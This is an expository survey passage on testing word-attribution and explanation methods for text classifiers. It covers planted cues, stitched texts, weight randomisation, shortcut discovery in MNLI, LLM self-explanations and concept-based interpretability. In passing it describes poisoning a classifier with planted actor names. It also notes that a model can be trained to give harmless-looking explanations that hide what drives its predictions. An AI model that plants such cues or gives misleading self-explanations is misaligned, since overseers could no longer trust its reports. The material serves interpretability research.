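The fourth step is to confirm that the classifier uses the cue. The classifiers trained with the cue labeled at least 99.7 percent of these texts correctly. Those trained without it labeled 50 percent correctly, no better than guessing between two labels, so the other words in the texts did not help predict the label. Learning the cue lowered the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered texts by at most 0.6 percentage points.

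Bastings and colleagues used three kinds of cue:

- One token: "#0" means one label and "#1" means the other.
- Token in context: "#0" and "#1" have these meanings only if a third invented token is also in the text.
- Ordered pair: both tokens are present, and whichever comes first gives the label.

For cues that need two tokens, they also inserted just one of the two into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that neither token alone predicted the label.

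The main measure is precision, the share of a cue's k tokens that appear among the top k tokens of the ranking, averaged over all the texts. The table shows the results for an LSTM and BERT on short film reviews. A random ranking would score below 0.10.

| Method | LSTM: one token | LSTM: in context | LSTM: ordered pair | BERT: one token | BERT: in context | BERT: ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
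| Gradient, length | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, average | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, 3,000 samples | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The first two rows use the same gradient, which has one number for each number in a token's embedding. These have to be combined into a single score. One option is the gradient's length, which is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. Another is the average, where positive and negative numbers cancel. A gradient of (3, −3) has a length of 4.24 but an average of 0. With BERT, scoring by length found the cue almost every time, while scoring by the average missed it more than half the time.

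Precision for Integrated Gradients also depended on the baseline. Its row uses a mask symbol or an unknown-word symbol to stand for an absent word. With the all-zero baseline that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend, precision for the one-token cue on BERT was 0.29 instead of 0.71.

Bastings and colleagues recommend the length of the gradient for finding simple cues in BERT. But a length is never negative, so this method can show that a token matters but not which class it supports. The recommendation also doesn't apply to the LSTM, where the method typically found only one of the two tokens in a pair. A method that found one kind of cue didn't always find another. On long film reviews, gradient times input always found a single token in the LSTM, but its precision for a token in context was 0.35.

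These figures come from one training run per classifier, and the models are now old. The procedure is more useful than the figures because anyone can repeat it with their own model and the kind of cue they are worried about.

### Rarer cues and real names

An invented token that always predicts the label is an extreme case. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) used real actors' names instead. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on excerpts from film reviews, after adding one actor's name to a few positive reviews and another's to a few negative ones.

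Names in 0.3 percent of the training reviews were enough to mislead the classifier. When the researchers replaced the original actor with the one from the negative reviews, accuracy on positive reviews fell from 84 to 54 percent. The opposite swap lowered accuracy on negative reviews from 70 to 33 percent. Misleading names still lowered accuracy by 4 points when each name was in only 0.1 percent of the training reviews and pointed to the wrong label a fifth of the time.

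Eshuijs and colleagues then compared the attribution of the planted name with that of a random name in the same review. This comparison checks for false alarms as well as misses, since a method that scored every name highly would fail. LIME separated the planted names from the random ones better than Integrated Gradients did.

So did a new method that Eshuijs and colleagues built from GPT-2's attention. It selects the attention heads (the parts of a layer that each compute their own attention weights) whose output clearly favours one label. For each token, it multiplies each selected head's attention weight by the amount of label information the head would take from that token, then adds up the results. Unlike raw attention weights, these scores can be negative. The method needs one forward pass, while LIME needed 3,000 in this experiment.

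With the selected heads switched off, misleading names lowered accuracy by an average of 6 points instead of 30, which is good evidence that those heads carried most of the effect. But Eshuijs and colleagues designed the method after studying how GPT-2 processes these names, so it had an advantage in this test. They also warn that when a model processes a whole sentence properly, the label information may end up at the final full stop, and the method would then rank the full stop first.

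### Texts stitched together from different classes

Planting a cue requires training a new classifier. *TextFocus* (Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues, 2024) instead tests attribution methods on an existing classifier by joining texts from different classes. A joined text might contain two positive reviews and two negative ones in random order. When the method explains the class "positive", its positive scores should be in the positive reviews and its negative scores in the negative ones.

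For each review, they add up the positive scores and divide by the number of tokens, then do the same with the sizes of the negative scores. If P stands for the positive totals and N for the negative ones,

$$\text{TextFocus} = \frac{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{other}}}{P_{\text{target}} + N_{\text{other}} + P_{\text{other}} + N_{\text{target}}}$$

The target texts are those from the class being explained. Suppose they have totals of 0.6 positive and 0.1 negative, and the other texts have 0.1 positive and 0.4 negative. The score is (0.6 + 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.4), or 0.83. Scores placed at random would give about 0.5.

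With versions of DistilBERT trained on three tasks, Integrated Gradients scored 0.92 on short film reviews, 0.83 on long ones and 0.94 on tweets labelled by emotion. LIME scored 0.90, 0.85 and 0.85 on the same tasks. The other four methods, including the plain gradient and gradient times input, scored about 0.5 on all three.

Mariotti and colleagues used the average of the gradient because the TextFocus score depends on signs. The average had also done badly at finding planted cues, where the length of the gradient did best on BERT, so the two sets of results need not conflict. The length could not do well on TextFocus even if it picked out exactly the right words, because it is never negative and a classifier that weighs evidence from both sides would be sensitive to words in both halves of the text.

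The test does not check whether a method credits the right words, so a method that gave all its credit to "the" in the positive reviews would get a perfect score. The test also assumes that evidence for a class appears only in texts of that class, but a positive review may criticise the acting. To limit this problem, Mariotti and colleagues used only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly.

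The classifiers had not trained on stitched texts, which raises the same worry as deleting words. Mariotti and colleagues repeated one review several times in a row and found that the ranking of its words stayed much the same in each copy. This is reassuring about position but gives little evidence of how opposing reviews affect each other. They also reordered the texts within a stitched text and saw no significant change.

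### Replacing the classifier's weights with random ones

Hanawa and colleagues checked whether their rankings of similar examples changed when they replaced the trained weights with random ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) had already proposed this test for attributions. If a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, its gradient is (w₁, w₂), so new weights give new scores. When Mariotti and colleagues randomised their classifier for short film reviews, the average TextFocus score of Integrated Gradients fell from 0.91 to 0.51, as it should.

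Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) reported less reassuring results in *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*. They compared the top-ranked quarter of tokens from a trained classifier with the top-ranked quarter from each of two other models. One was a classifier trained from a different random start, which made nearly the same predictions. The other was the original classifier with random weights in its final layers. The table shows the tokens two lists shared as a percentage of all tokens in either list, averaged over four models and four datasets. Two random lists would share about 14 percent.

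| Method | Two trained classifiers | Trained and randomised |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 68 | 69 |
| SmoothGrad | 67 | 64 |
| Integrated Gradients | 56 | 50 |
| Kernel SHAP | 65 | 29 |

Only Kernel SHAP's lists changed much more when the final layers were random than when the classifier was retrained. But Zafar and colleagues did not randomize the encoder, the large pretrained part of the network that turns tokens into embeddings. The lists from the three gradient-based methods may have stayed similar because most of the network was the same. These methods also used the length of the gradient or a similar unsigned score, which would not show whether a word had switched from supporting a class to opposing it.

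Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, kept the signs of the scores. They randomised a BERT classifier layer by layer, starting from the output, and the cosine similarity between the old and new Integrated Gradients scores fell to around zero. Image scores had kept the outline of the picture after randomisation, because the method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's brightness. In text, a token's score is a sum over hundreds of embedding numbers, and Kokhlikyan and colleagues think this removes the effect.

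Zafar and colleagues also found that the rankings for randomised classifiers beat random rankings on a removal test. A network with random final layers still responds more to some words than to others, and a faithful method should find those words, so this result need not be a failure, though Zafar and colleagues count it as one.

Randomisation can expose a specific flaw in a ranking method. *Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) examined a version of leaving one word out that replaces the word with likely alternatives from BERT and averages the classifier's outputs. The alternatives include the original word. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gives "hot" a probability of 0.9997, so the average is almost entirely the classifier's output for the original sentence. The score for "hot" is therefore close to zero whatever the classifier does, and it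 remained so when Pham and colleagues randomised the classifier's final layer three times.

This happens often, since BERT guessed the exact missing word between 49 and 65 percent of the time on three datasets. A word can therefore score near zero just because it is predictable. Excluding the original word from the alternatives would avoid this, but the remaining alternatives would often be words that hardly anyone would write there.

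As with similar examples, passing a randomisation test is only weak evidence. Failing it isn't conclusive either, because a method can fail for reasons other than ignoring the weights, as *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues.

### Patterns that were already in the data

Planted cues show whether a method can find a cue that researchers made the model learn. Real training data also contain patterns that nobody planted, which a classifier may or may not use. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) built a system that looks for these patterns and then tests whether a trained classifier depends on them.

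The main example is MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled entailment, contradiction or neutral. Entailment means that the second sentence (the hypothesis) follows from the first (the premise).

The search started with 5,000 training pairs. The language model GPT-4o processed them in batches, without their labels, and generated surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. For example, a line might check whether the hypothesis contains "no" or "never". This gave 625 candidates, and 172 remained after a second language model, Qwen3-32B, checked the code and the system merged duplicates.

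A statistical filter then used the odds ratio to measure how strongly each pattern was associated with a label. For negation words in the hypothesis, the published rates imply that about 316 of 1,000 contradictions and 280 of 2,000 other pairs would contain one. The odds of contradiction are 316 to 280 with a negation word and 684 to 1,720 without, and dividing the first by the second gives an odds ratio of about 2.8. A pattern had to have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and pass a significance test in two separate parts of the data. The system kept the ten patterns with the best combined score for odds ratio, frequency and how well they predicted the label.

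The first test of whether the classifier relies on a pattern found in the data uses pairs that have the pattern but not the label it usually goes with. For example, if the classifier calls non-contradictory pairs with negation contradictions more often than it does pairs without negation, it may be relying on negation. All ten patterns passed this test for both BERT and RoBERTa.

In the last stage, GPT-4o rewrites a pair to remove the pattern while keeping the relation between the two sentences. Code checks that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B checks whether the relation is unchanged. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the classifier relies on the pattern if the probability of the associated label falls by more than 3 points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

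| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average fall for BERT, in points | Edited pairs | Relied on by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 15.0 | 106 | Both |
| Over half of the shorter sentence shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 13.2 | 188 | Both |
| Over 40 percent of all distinct words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 11.4 | 141 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 11.1 | 93 | Both |
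| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 8.6 | 152 | Both |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 7.9 | 421 | Both |
| Words like "all" or "none" in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.05 | 10.1 | 47 | BERT |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 6.8 | 78 | BERT |
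| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 6.7 | 75 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 7.4 | 27 | Neither |

BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The strength of a pattern in the data poorly predicted its effect on the model. Shared words, for example, had some of the lowest odds ratios and the largest effects.

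The pattern with the highest odds ratio failed the test for both models, and Ravuru and Srivastava cite this as a sign that a strong association doesn't guarantee that a model uses the pattern. They are right about the principle, but this example is weak evidence for it. The test had only 27 edited pairs and, by their own estimate, about a one in three chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed. BERT's average fall of 7.4 points was almost as large as the 7.9 for negation words, which passed with 421 pairs. The pattern is also nearly a special case of another in the table, the mix of words like "all" and "none", which BERT did rely on. RoBERTa's result for "there is" followed by "no" is a better example, because 78 edited pairs showed practically no effect.

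The edits are a possible source of error. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found that 5 had shifted the meaning, for instance by changing "never" to "rarely". If one edit in ten turns a contradiction into a neutral pair, even a perfect classifier's probabilities could fall by up to 10 points on average. That can't easily explain the three patterns that only BERT relied on, because RoBERTa's probabilities fell by less than 3 points on the same edited pairs. The result for shared words also has separate support from HANS, a test set built to detect classifiers that rely on word overlap. BERT was right only about 52 percent of the time on HANS, and guessing would give 50 percent. The results for negation words and sentence length are less certain.

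The ten patterns also overlap, since three measure shared words and six involve negation or words like "always". When a pair contained several patterns, GPT-4o usually removed them together, so the fall for each pattern is an upper limit on that pattern's own effect.

A ranking of single words could show that BERT relies on "never", but not that it relies on the number of shared words or the length of the hypothesis. Those two patterns depend on whole sentences or sentence pairs, so no word in the list represents them.

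### Why no sentiment pattern passed

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the same search on short and long film reviews. It found ten patterns of words for each set, such as "superb", "excellent" or "wonderful" for positive reviews, with average odds ratios of about 5. Five patterns for the short reviews and eight for the long ones occurred in enough texts to test. By this measure, BERT relied on none of them. The average change in probability was 0.3 points for the short reviews and 0.7 for the long ones.

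Their explanation is that the task is about sentiment words. An editor who removes "superb" from a review but keeps it just as positive has to express the praise another way, and the classifier should then give the same answer. Word overlap is different because two sentences can share most of their words and still contradict each other.

BERT may still rely on sentiment words despite this result. A program that just counted positive words would also pass the test if the editor replaced "superb" with "terrific". Deleting "superb" might still lower the probability of "positive", so a ranking could correctly put the word first even though this test found no shortcut. The sentiment results also come from a single training run of one model.

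A search on online comments shows that it can be hard to separate a shortcut from real evidence. Both BERT and RoBERTa relied on all ten patterns it found, six of which contained words for religious, racial or other groups. Removing these words lowered the probability of "toxic" by more than 40 points. Relying on them this heavily is a serious fault in a program that moderates comments. But the largest fall, about 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot". Insults are part of what makes a comment toxic, so someone still has to decide which patterns a classifier should not use.

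The system also can't find patterns that are hard to write as a line of code, such as topic or tone, so finding no shortcut is weaker evidence than finding one.

### Why words marked by people are not a known answer

Comparing a ranking with the words that annotators marked is easy, but those words reflect what a model should do, as Jacovi and Goldberg noted. A planted cue is a known answer because the researchers have confirmed that the classifier uses it, whereas nobody has confirmed that it uses the marked words.

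Mariotti and colleagues recall an image classifier that told huskies from wolves by the snow in the background. An annotator would mark the animal, so a faithful explanation that pointed to the snow would score low against the annotation. Similarly, Bastings and colleagues describe BERT classifiers that largely ignored the rest of a film review if it contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". If the annotators had marked the criticism of the plot, a ranking with "3" at the top would look wrong even though it was right about the classifier.

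Basu and Chakraborty found practically no correlation between agreement with human markings and success on their removal test. Pham and colleagues compared ordinary LIME with a version that fills the gaps with words from BERT. Ordinary LIME agreed slightly better with the words that people had marked, but the BERT version did slightly better when the researchers deleted each method's top words from the training texts, trained new classifiers and measured the drop in accuracy.

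Human markings can still help define a cue. If annotators agree that a certain word should decide the label, researchers can change that word in many texts and check whether the classifier's answer changes as it should. The evidence then comes from the classifier's answers, and the markings only suggest which words to test.

A word ranking's agreement with human judgment is weakest as evidence when someone has a reason to make the classifier look good, because a model can be trained to give harmless-looking explanations while its predictions hardly change.

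## What a word ranking can show about reasoning

Even a ranking that passes all these tests leaves the model's rule unknown, and a small example shows why.

### Two rules with one ranking

Take the premise "The shop is open" and the hypothesis "The shop is not open". Two simple programs both label this pair a contradiction:

- Rule A answers "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains "not".
- Rule B answers "contradiction" if exactly one of the two sentences contains "not".

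If "contradiction" scores 1 and any other answer scores 0, deleting "not" lowers the score from 1 to 0 for both programs, and deleting any of the other eight words leaves it unchanged. Both programs therefore get the same ranking, with "not" alone at the top.

A more elaborate method based on deletion wouldn't distinguish the two rules. Nine words can be kept or deleted in 512 combinations, and the premise doesn't contain "not" in any of them, so the rules give the same answer every time. Shapley values and LIME scores would therefore be the same for both rules. Both would also pass the removal tests perfectly, because removing "not" takes away the whole score and keeping only "not" preserves it.

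New pairs separate the rules easily:

| Premise | Hypothesis | Rule A | Rule B | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop is open | The shop is not open | Contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| The shop is not open | The shop is not open | Contradiction | No contradiction | No contradiction |
| The shop is not open | The shop is open | No contradiction | Contradiction | Contradiction |

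Some word scores also differ for the pair with "not" in both sentences. Under rule A, only the "not" in the hypothesis matters. Under rule B, deleting either "not" raises the score from 0 to 1, so leaving one word out gives each a score of −1. But their Shapley values under rule B are both zero, because whichever "not" is added first raises the score by 1 and the other lowers it by 1. Someone who saw only the Shapley values would conclude that neither word mattered.

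Sun describes methods that score pairs of words, which can represent a match between a name in a claim and the same name in the evidence. For the pair with two "not"s, the joint effect of the two words is −2 under rule B and 0 under rule A. For the original pair, even these methods can't separate the rules, since all 512 answers are the same. The choice of text matters more here than the choice of method. (The impossibility theorem described earlier also depends on models that agree near one input and differ elsewhere.)

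Rule A is plausible, given Ravuru and Srivastava's evidence that BERT relies partly on negation words in the hypothesis. Rule B does not amount to understanding either, because it would call "The shop is open" and "The shop is not closed" a contradiction. Another pair is therefore needed to distinguish it from a program that uses the meaning of the sentences. No finite number of tests can prove that a classifier follows a particular rule. Each pair eliminates every rule that predicts an answer different from the classifier's, but somebody has to think of the rival rules first.

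### How BERT's apparent grasp of arguments fell to chance

A well-known early case shows how much such tests can change conclusions about a model's reasoning. *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments* (Niven and Kao, 2019) studied a task in which a model is given a claim and a reason, and must choose the right one of two warrants, which are unstated assumptions that could connect the reason to the claim. In one example, the claim is "Google is not a harmful monopoly" and the reason is "People can choose not to use Google". The right warrant is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

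In its best run, BERT chose correctly 77 percent of the time, close to the 80 percent average for people without training. Niven and Kao were suspicious because the task needs background knowledge that the texts don't supply. They looked at the examples BERT consistently got right across runs and noticed certain words in the warrants, especially "not". In 64 percent of all examples, only one of the two warrants contained "not", and that warrant was the correct choice in 61 percent of those cases.

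They then trained BERT on the warrants alone. Without the claim and the reason, there was no argument to understand, but the best run still reached 71 percent.

For the decisive test, Niven and Kao added a mirrored copy of each example, with the claim negated so that the other warrant was correct. If the claim is "Google is a harmful monopoly", the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to Google. A program that uses only the warrants picks the same one both times, so it gets one right and one wrong. On the mirrored test set, BERT averaged 50 percent, the same as guessing, and its best run reached 53 percent.

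Niven and Kao also tried to account for each point of the original 77 percent. They attributed 71 points to cues in the warrants, four to adding the reason and two to adding the claim. This is less convincing, because the figures come from the best runs of separately trained models, and the gains may not add up. The word "not" alone explains little of the result. On the test examples, choosing the warrant with "not" was right only 52 percent of the time, and BERT relied on the word less than simpler models did. Niven and Kao think BERT had learned when to ignore it and use subtler combinations of cues. A word list with "not" at the top would have pointed to the right kind of problem but missed most of the cues.

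The result comes from a 2018 model trained on 1,210 examples, so it doesn't show what current models can do. The mirrored test is still useful because nobody has to identify all the cues in advance.

### A cue that is enough on its own

The 71 percent accuracy from warrants alone is weaker evidence than the mirrored test. Researchers had similarly found that sentence-pair classifiers trained only on the hypotheses did better than chance, but this doesn't prove that classifiers trained on both sentences ignore the premise.

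Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, object that a model trained without the premise has to use cues in the hypothesis. Its success shows that the cues exist, but a model given both sentences may not rely on them. To check, they edited the context of examples that a model without the context had labelled correctly, so that the correct label changed but the cues in the rest of the example stayed the same. Models trained on the full input were able to use the new context and override strong cues.

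*Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) repeated this kind of test on more tasks and datasets, but found that models trained on full inputs sometimes still relied on the cues, depending on the task and the data. Each classifier therefore has to be tested for this reliance, by changing the rest of the input while leaving the cue in place.

A sufficiency score calls for similar caution, since the classifier might use the same words differently in the full message.

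### When the classifier writes its answer

Many people now classify texts by asking a language model for the label. Each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next token, so a ranking depends on whether the method can credit the model's own words or only those in the text.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, by Giang Nguyen of Guide Labs, gives the example of translating "The dog is black" into "Le chien est noir". Most of the credit for "noir" goes to "Le chien est" if the words already generated can receive credit, and to "black" if only words in the prompt can.

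To measure the effect, Nguyen applied Integrated Gradients to short answers that the language model OLMoE gave to 120 factual questions. Ignoring plus and minus signs, the model's own words received 29 percent of the credit, the question 25 percent, and the general instructions 10 percent. The remaining 36 percent went to formatting tokens, much of it to a token that only marks the start of the text.

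It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the question had little influence on the answer, because the question may also have shaped the words that received the credit. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy. Keeping the model's words fixed and giving credit only to the prompt also changed the order of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.63 and on average shared only 56 percent of their top five tokens. Explaining the token's probability instead of its raw score changed the order about as much, with a correlation of 0.62.

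The problem is probably worse for longer answers. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) found that the first words a model generates depend mostly on the prompt, while later words depend increasingly on what the model has already written.

One way to avoid this in classification is to have the model write the label first. The ranking then covers only the instructions and the customer's message, because the model has written no earlier words that could receive credit. But the model can't work through a difficult message in writing before it answers.

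### Asking the model which words mattered

A language model can also name the words behind its own answer. Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in text classification*, tried this with four models on film reviews in English, Danish and Italian, and on news articles that might contain signs of forced labour. If a model gave the right label, they asked it which words supported that label. At first, the models returned about 80 percent of the words in a review, while human annotators chose about 30 percent, so the researchers limited how many words a model could return for a review.

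They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. On English reviews, three of the four models had a kappa between 0.53 and 0.60 with the human choices, and the fourth had about 0.33. The words that layer-wise relevance propagation ranked highest mostly had a kappa near zero with both the human choices and the models' own. On the news articles, the models' agreement with people ranged from 0.06 to 0.44, depending on the model and the sign of forced labour.

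Brandl and Eberle then masked each set of words and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. The words chosen by people, by the models and by relevance propagation did about equally well overall. Brandl and Eberle conclude that the models' own selections are good explanations because they are more plausible and about as faithful.

But the human result gives a reason to doubt that the models were reporting how they reached their answers. The annotators knew nothing about the models, yet the words they picked did just as well in the masking test. A model could therefore match that result by picking words that generally express praise or criticism, without any access to its own decision process. One could test for such access by asking a different model to pick words for the same answer and comparing the two selections. The study also left out wrong answers, where an accurate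 explanation might be most useful.

Patil's *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations* (2025) did include wrong answers. DeepSeek-R1 labelled more than 100,000 texts and wrote an explanation for each. Patil separately trained linear classifiers on the same tasks and used them to find up to five words in each text that supported a label and up to five that counted against it. The table shows the average percentage of the words found with logistic regression that appeared in DeepSeek-R1's explanations.

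| Task | Supporting words, right answers | Supporting words, wrong answers | Opposing words, right answers | Opposing words, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of entity | 51.5 | 30.2 | 12.0 | 21.1 |
| News topic | 53.4 | 47.2 | 15.4 | 24.7 |
| Film review | 27.7 | 21.2 | 13.0 | 19.8 |

When DeepSeek-R1 was right, its explanations mentioned more supporting words and fewer opposing ones. Patil takes this as a sign that the explanations reflect real evidence in the text, but notes that the linear classifiers can't show how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers.

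The pattern may also have a simpler cause, since it would appear if explanations just justified whatever label the model had given. By Patil's description of the experiments, a word counts as supporting or opposing the label that the linear classifier predicts. Suppose the linear classifier correctly labels a news story as business and DeepSeek-R1 wrongly labels it as technology. An explanation meant to justify technology will naturally mention words that count against business.

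Patil also deleted the words from the news stories and ran DeepSeek-R1 again. Accuracy was 84.8 percent without the supporting words, 85.4 percent without random words and 87.7 percent without the opposing words. So the supporting words mattered only slightly more than random ones. The improvement from deleting opposing words shows that those words affected some answers, but the improvement may partly reflect the linear classifier's accuracy. Deleting words that oppose the linear classifier's answer pushes DeepSeek-R1 toward that answer, which raises accuracy when the linear classifier is right.

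### Did the model use the passage?

To test highlights more sharply, researchers need cases where they know what a model relied on. Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, created such cases by giving models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. For example, a model that would normally place the headquarters of the football club Newport County in Newport gets a passage that puts them in Ankara. The model used the passage if it answers "Ankara" and relied on memory if it answers "Newport".

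Sun and colleagues then tried to predict which source a model had used from the five highest word scores in the passage. Scores from leaving out one word at a time typically removed about 20 percent of the uncertainty, where 100 percent would mean that the source could always be predicted from the scores. Scores from Integrated Gradients and attention removed about 9 percent. This surprised Sun and colleagues, because both methods had done well on removal tests.

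Integrated Gradients was much better at finding the answer itself, typically ranking the answer word around third when a model had used a single contradicting passage. So a highlight on "Ankara" can be in the right place even when the scores barely indicate whether the model relied on the passage.

In long texts with two passages, leaving one word out and Integrated Gradients also favoured the later passage, while the two attention-based methods favoured the earlier one. Some of this position bias may reflect how the models use long texts, but a user who compared two methods could get different answers about which passage mattered.

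Sun and colleagues' own method, MechLight, did best overall. It finds the attention head that most favours the model's answer over the rival one and uses that head's attention weights as word scores. With two passages, it removed about 25 percent of the uncertainty. However, it needs both candidate answers in advance, and it chooses the head according to which one the model gave. This may build part of the result into the method. The models were small, at most 7 billion parameters, and the test can't be used when the passage and the model's memory agree.

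### Evidence from inside the model

Another approach is to look for concepts inside the network and change them. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*, do this with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a model's internal state using only a few active components at a time. If h is the list of numbers that represents a text at some layer, the autoencoder computes

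$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Each number in z measures how strongly one concept is active, and σ sets all but the largest to zero. The reconstructed state ĥ should be close to h. To test a concept, the researchers set its number to zero, pass the changed state through the rest of the model and check whether the label changes.

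Their version, ClassifSAE, also trains a small classifier to predict the model's label from some of the concepts, which encourages those concepts to capture information relevant to the task. They tested it on seven language models and four tasks, using up to 20 concepts. Replacing the original state with the reconstruction preserved 96 to 98 percent of the labels. Removing a concept from texts where it was active changed the label in 10 to 18 percent of cases on average, depending on the model.

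A rival method, HI-Concept, changed between 7 and 34 percent of labels, but its concepts were harder to interpret. Each concept was active in about half of the texts, compared with about a tenth for ClassifSAE, and the texts in which it was active had less in common. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods still involve a trade-off between how much concepts influence the label and how easy they are to interpret.

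A successful intervention is stronger evidence than a word's high rank, because it changes something inside the model while leaving the text intact. Still, it may not show which rule the model uses. If removing a "negation" concept changes the answer for the shop example, that result fits both rule A and rule B. A concept that was active only when exactly one of the two sentences was negated would favour rule B, but researchers would have to test it on pairs like those in the earlier table. Most of the concepts in the study also came from a layer near the output, so researchers can learn little from them about how the model got from words to concepts.

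Guide Labs instead built a language model, Steerling-8B, to expose its concepts from the start. As *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* explains, the team compiled more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained the model to route its output through them. In outline, the final internal state is a sum of one vector k_c for each concept c and a part u for everything the concepts don't cover. If W_y holds the output weights for token y, the score of that token is

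$$\ell_y = \sum_c k_c \cdot W_y + u \cdot W_y$$

so each concept has an exact contribution. Suppose the score for "Billing" is 3, of which a payments concept contributes 1.8, a complaints concept 0.4 and the uncovered part 0.8. The team can also strengthen or suppress a concept and observe how the output changes.

This lowers performance somewhat. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of the average for open models of similar size, which used roughly 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training. The drop did not grow with scale in the team's experiments.

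The sum is exact only for the step from the concepts to the output. An ordinary transformer still works out which concepts apply to the text, and it could activate the payments concept because of a shortcut. The part that the named concepts don't cover has no description, so the larger it is, the less those concepts explain.

Some of the largest research groups have become less ambitious about complete explanations. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. This has proved difficult, and the team now focuses more on work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

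Lindsey also gives a reason to keep looking inside models. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written explanations may leave out more of how they reached their answers.

### Refuting a rule and choosing the next test

Word rankings are much better at ruling out an explanation than at proving one. For example, someone might claim that a classifier calls the shop example a contradiction because the two sentences share most of their words. Deleting "not" makes the sentences identical, so under that rule the answer should still be "contradiction". If the answer changes, the claim is wrong, and so is every other rule based only on shared words. Rules A and B would both still be possible.

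A ranking can also refute a claim about what a classifier ignores. If a company says its program ignores customers' names, but replacing one name with another changes the class of a message, the company is wrong about at least that message.

The reverse inference is much weaker. As the example of "refund" and "reimbursement" showed, a classifier can use a word that scores zero.

The most valuable use of a ranking may be to suggest what to test next. Niven and Kao started from words that kept turning up in easy examples, and ended with a test that didn't depend on any single word. The same approach works for the help desk. If "refund" is at the top of the Billing list, two possible rules are that any message with that word goes to Billing, and that any message asking for money back does. These messages separate them:

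| Message | If the word decides | If the request decides |
|---|---|---|
| The refund page crashes when I open it | Billing | Technical |
| Please send my money back | Not settled by this rule | Billing |

Only the message about the crashing page can distinguish the two rules. Sending "Please send my money back" to Billing would fit both, since the classifier could have learned "money" as another cue. A result from one message could be a fluke, so it is better to write perhaps 20 that mention refunds while reporting a technical fault, with the rest of the wording varied. Classifiers rarely follow one rule every time. If 17 of the 20 go to Billing, the word usually outweighs the rest of the message. If only 2 do, the simple word rule is wrong, and the next step is to find what those two messages have in common.

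## How people read highlighted words, and how to present them

Someone who sees only the Billing list, and not the 20 test messages, will usually come up with their own reason why "refund" counts. This can happen even when the word scores are exact, as it did with a classifier for fake hotel reviews.

### Why "Chicago" counts toward a fake review

Qu, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?*, trained a logistic regression classifier on 1,600 reviews of Chicago hotels, half written by travellers and half invented by paid online workers. The classifier used single words and had an average F1 score of 0.88 on reviews held back from training. "Chicago" was one of 14 words that consistently counted toward "fake", along with "luxury", "husband" and "towels". Words that counted toward "genuine" included "bathroom", "street" and "Michigan".

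The contribution of "Chicago" is exact because the classifier is additive, but it doesn't show why "Chicago" suggests a fake review while "Michigan", also a place name, suggests a real one. The likely reason is that people who invent reviews tend to repeat the hotel's full name, which often includes the city, while real guests mention nearby streets and landmarks.

To find reasons like this, Qu and colleagues gave 30 of the classifier's words to four language models and asked what writing patterns might explain them. This produced nine patterns, such as heavy emphasis on luxury and the use of family members to make a story believable. The same models classified the reviews with and without the patterns in their instructions. Including them raised accuracy by 2 to 5 percentage points for every model, though the best model's F1 score was only 0.66. Since the models received all nine patterns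 together, the test doesn't show which are real.

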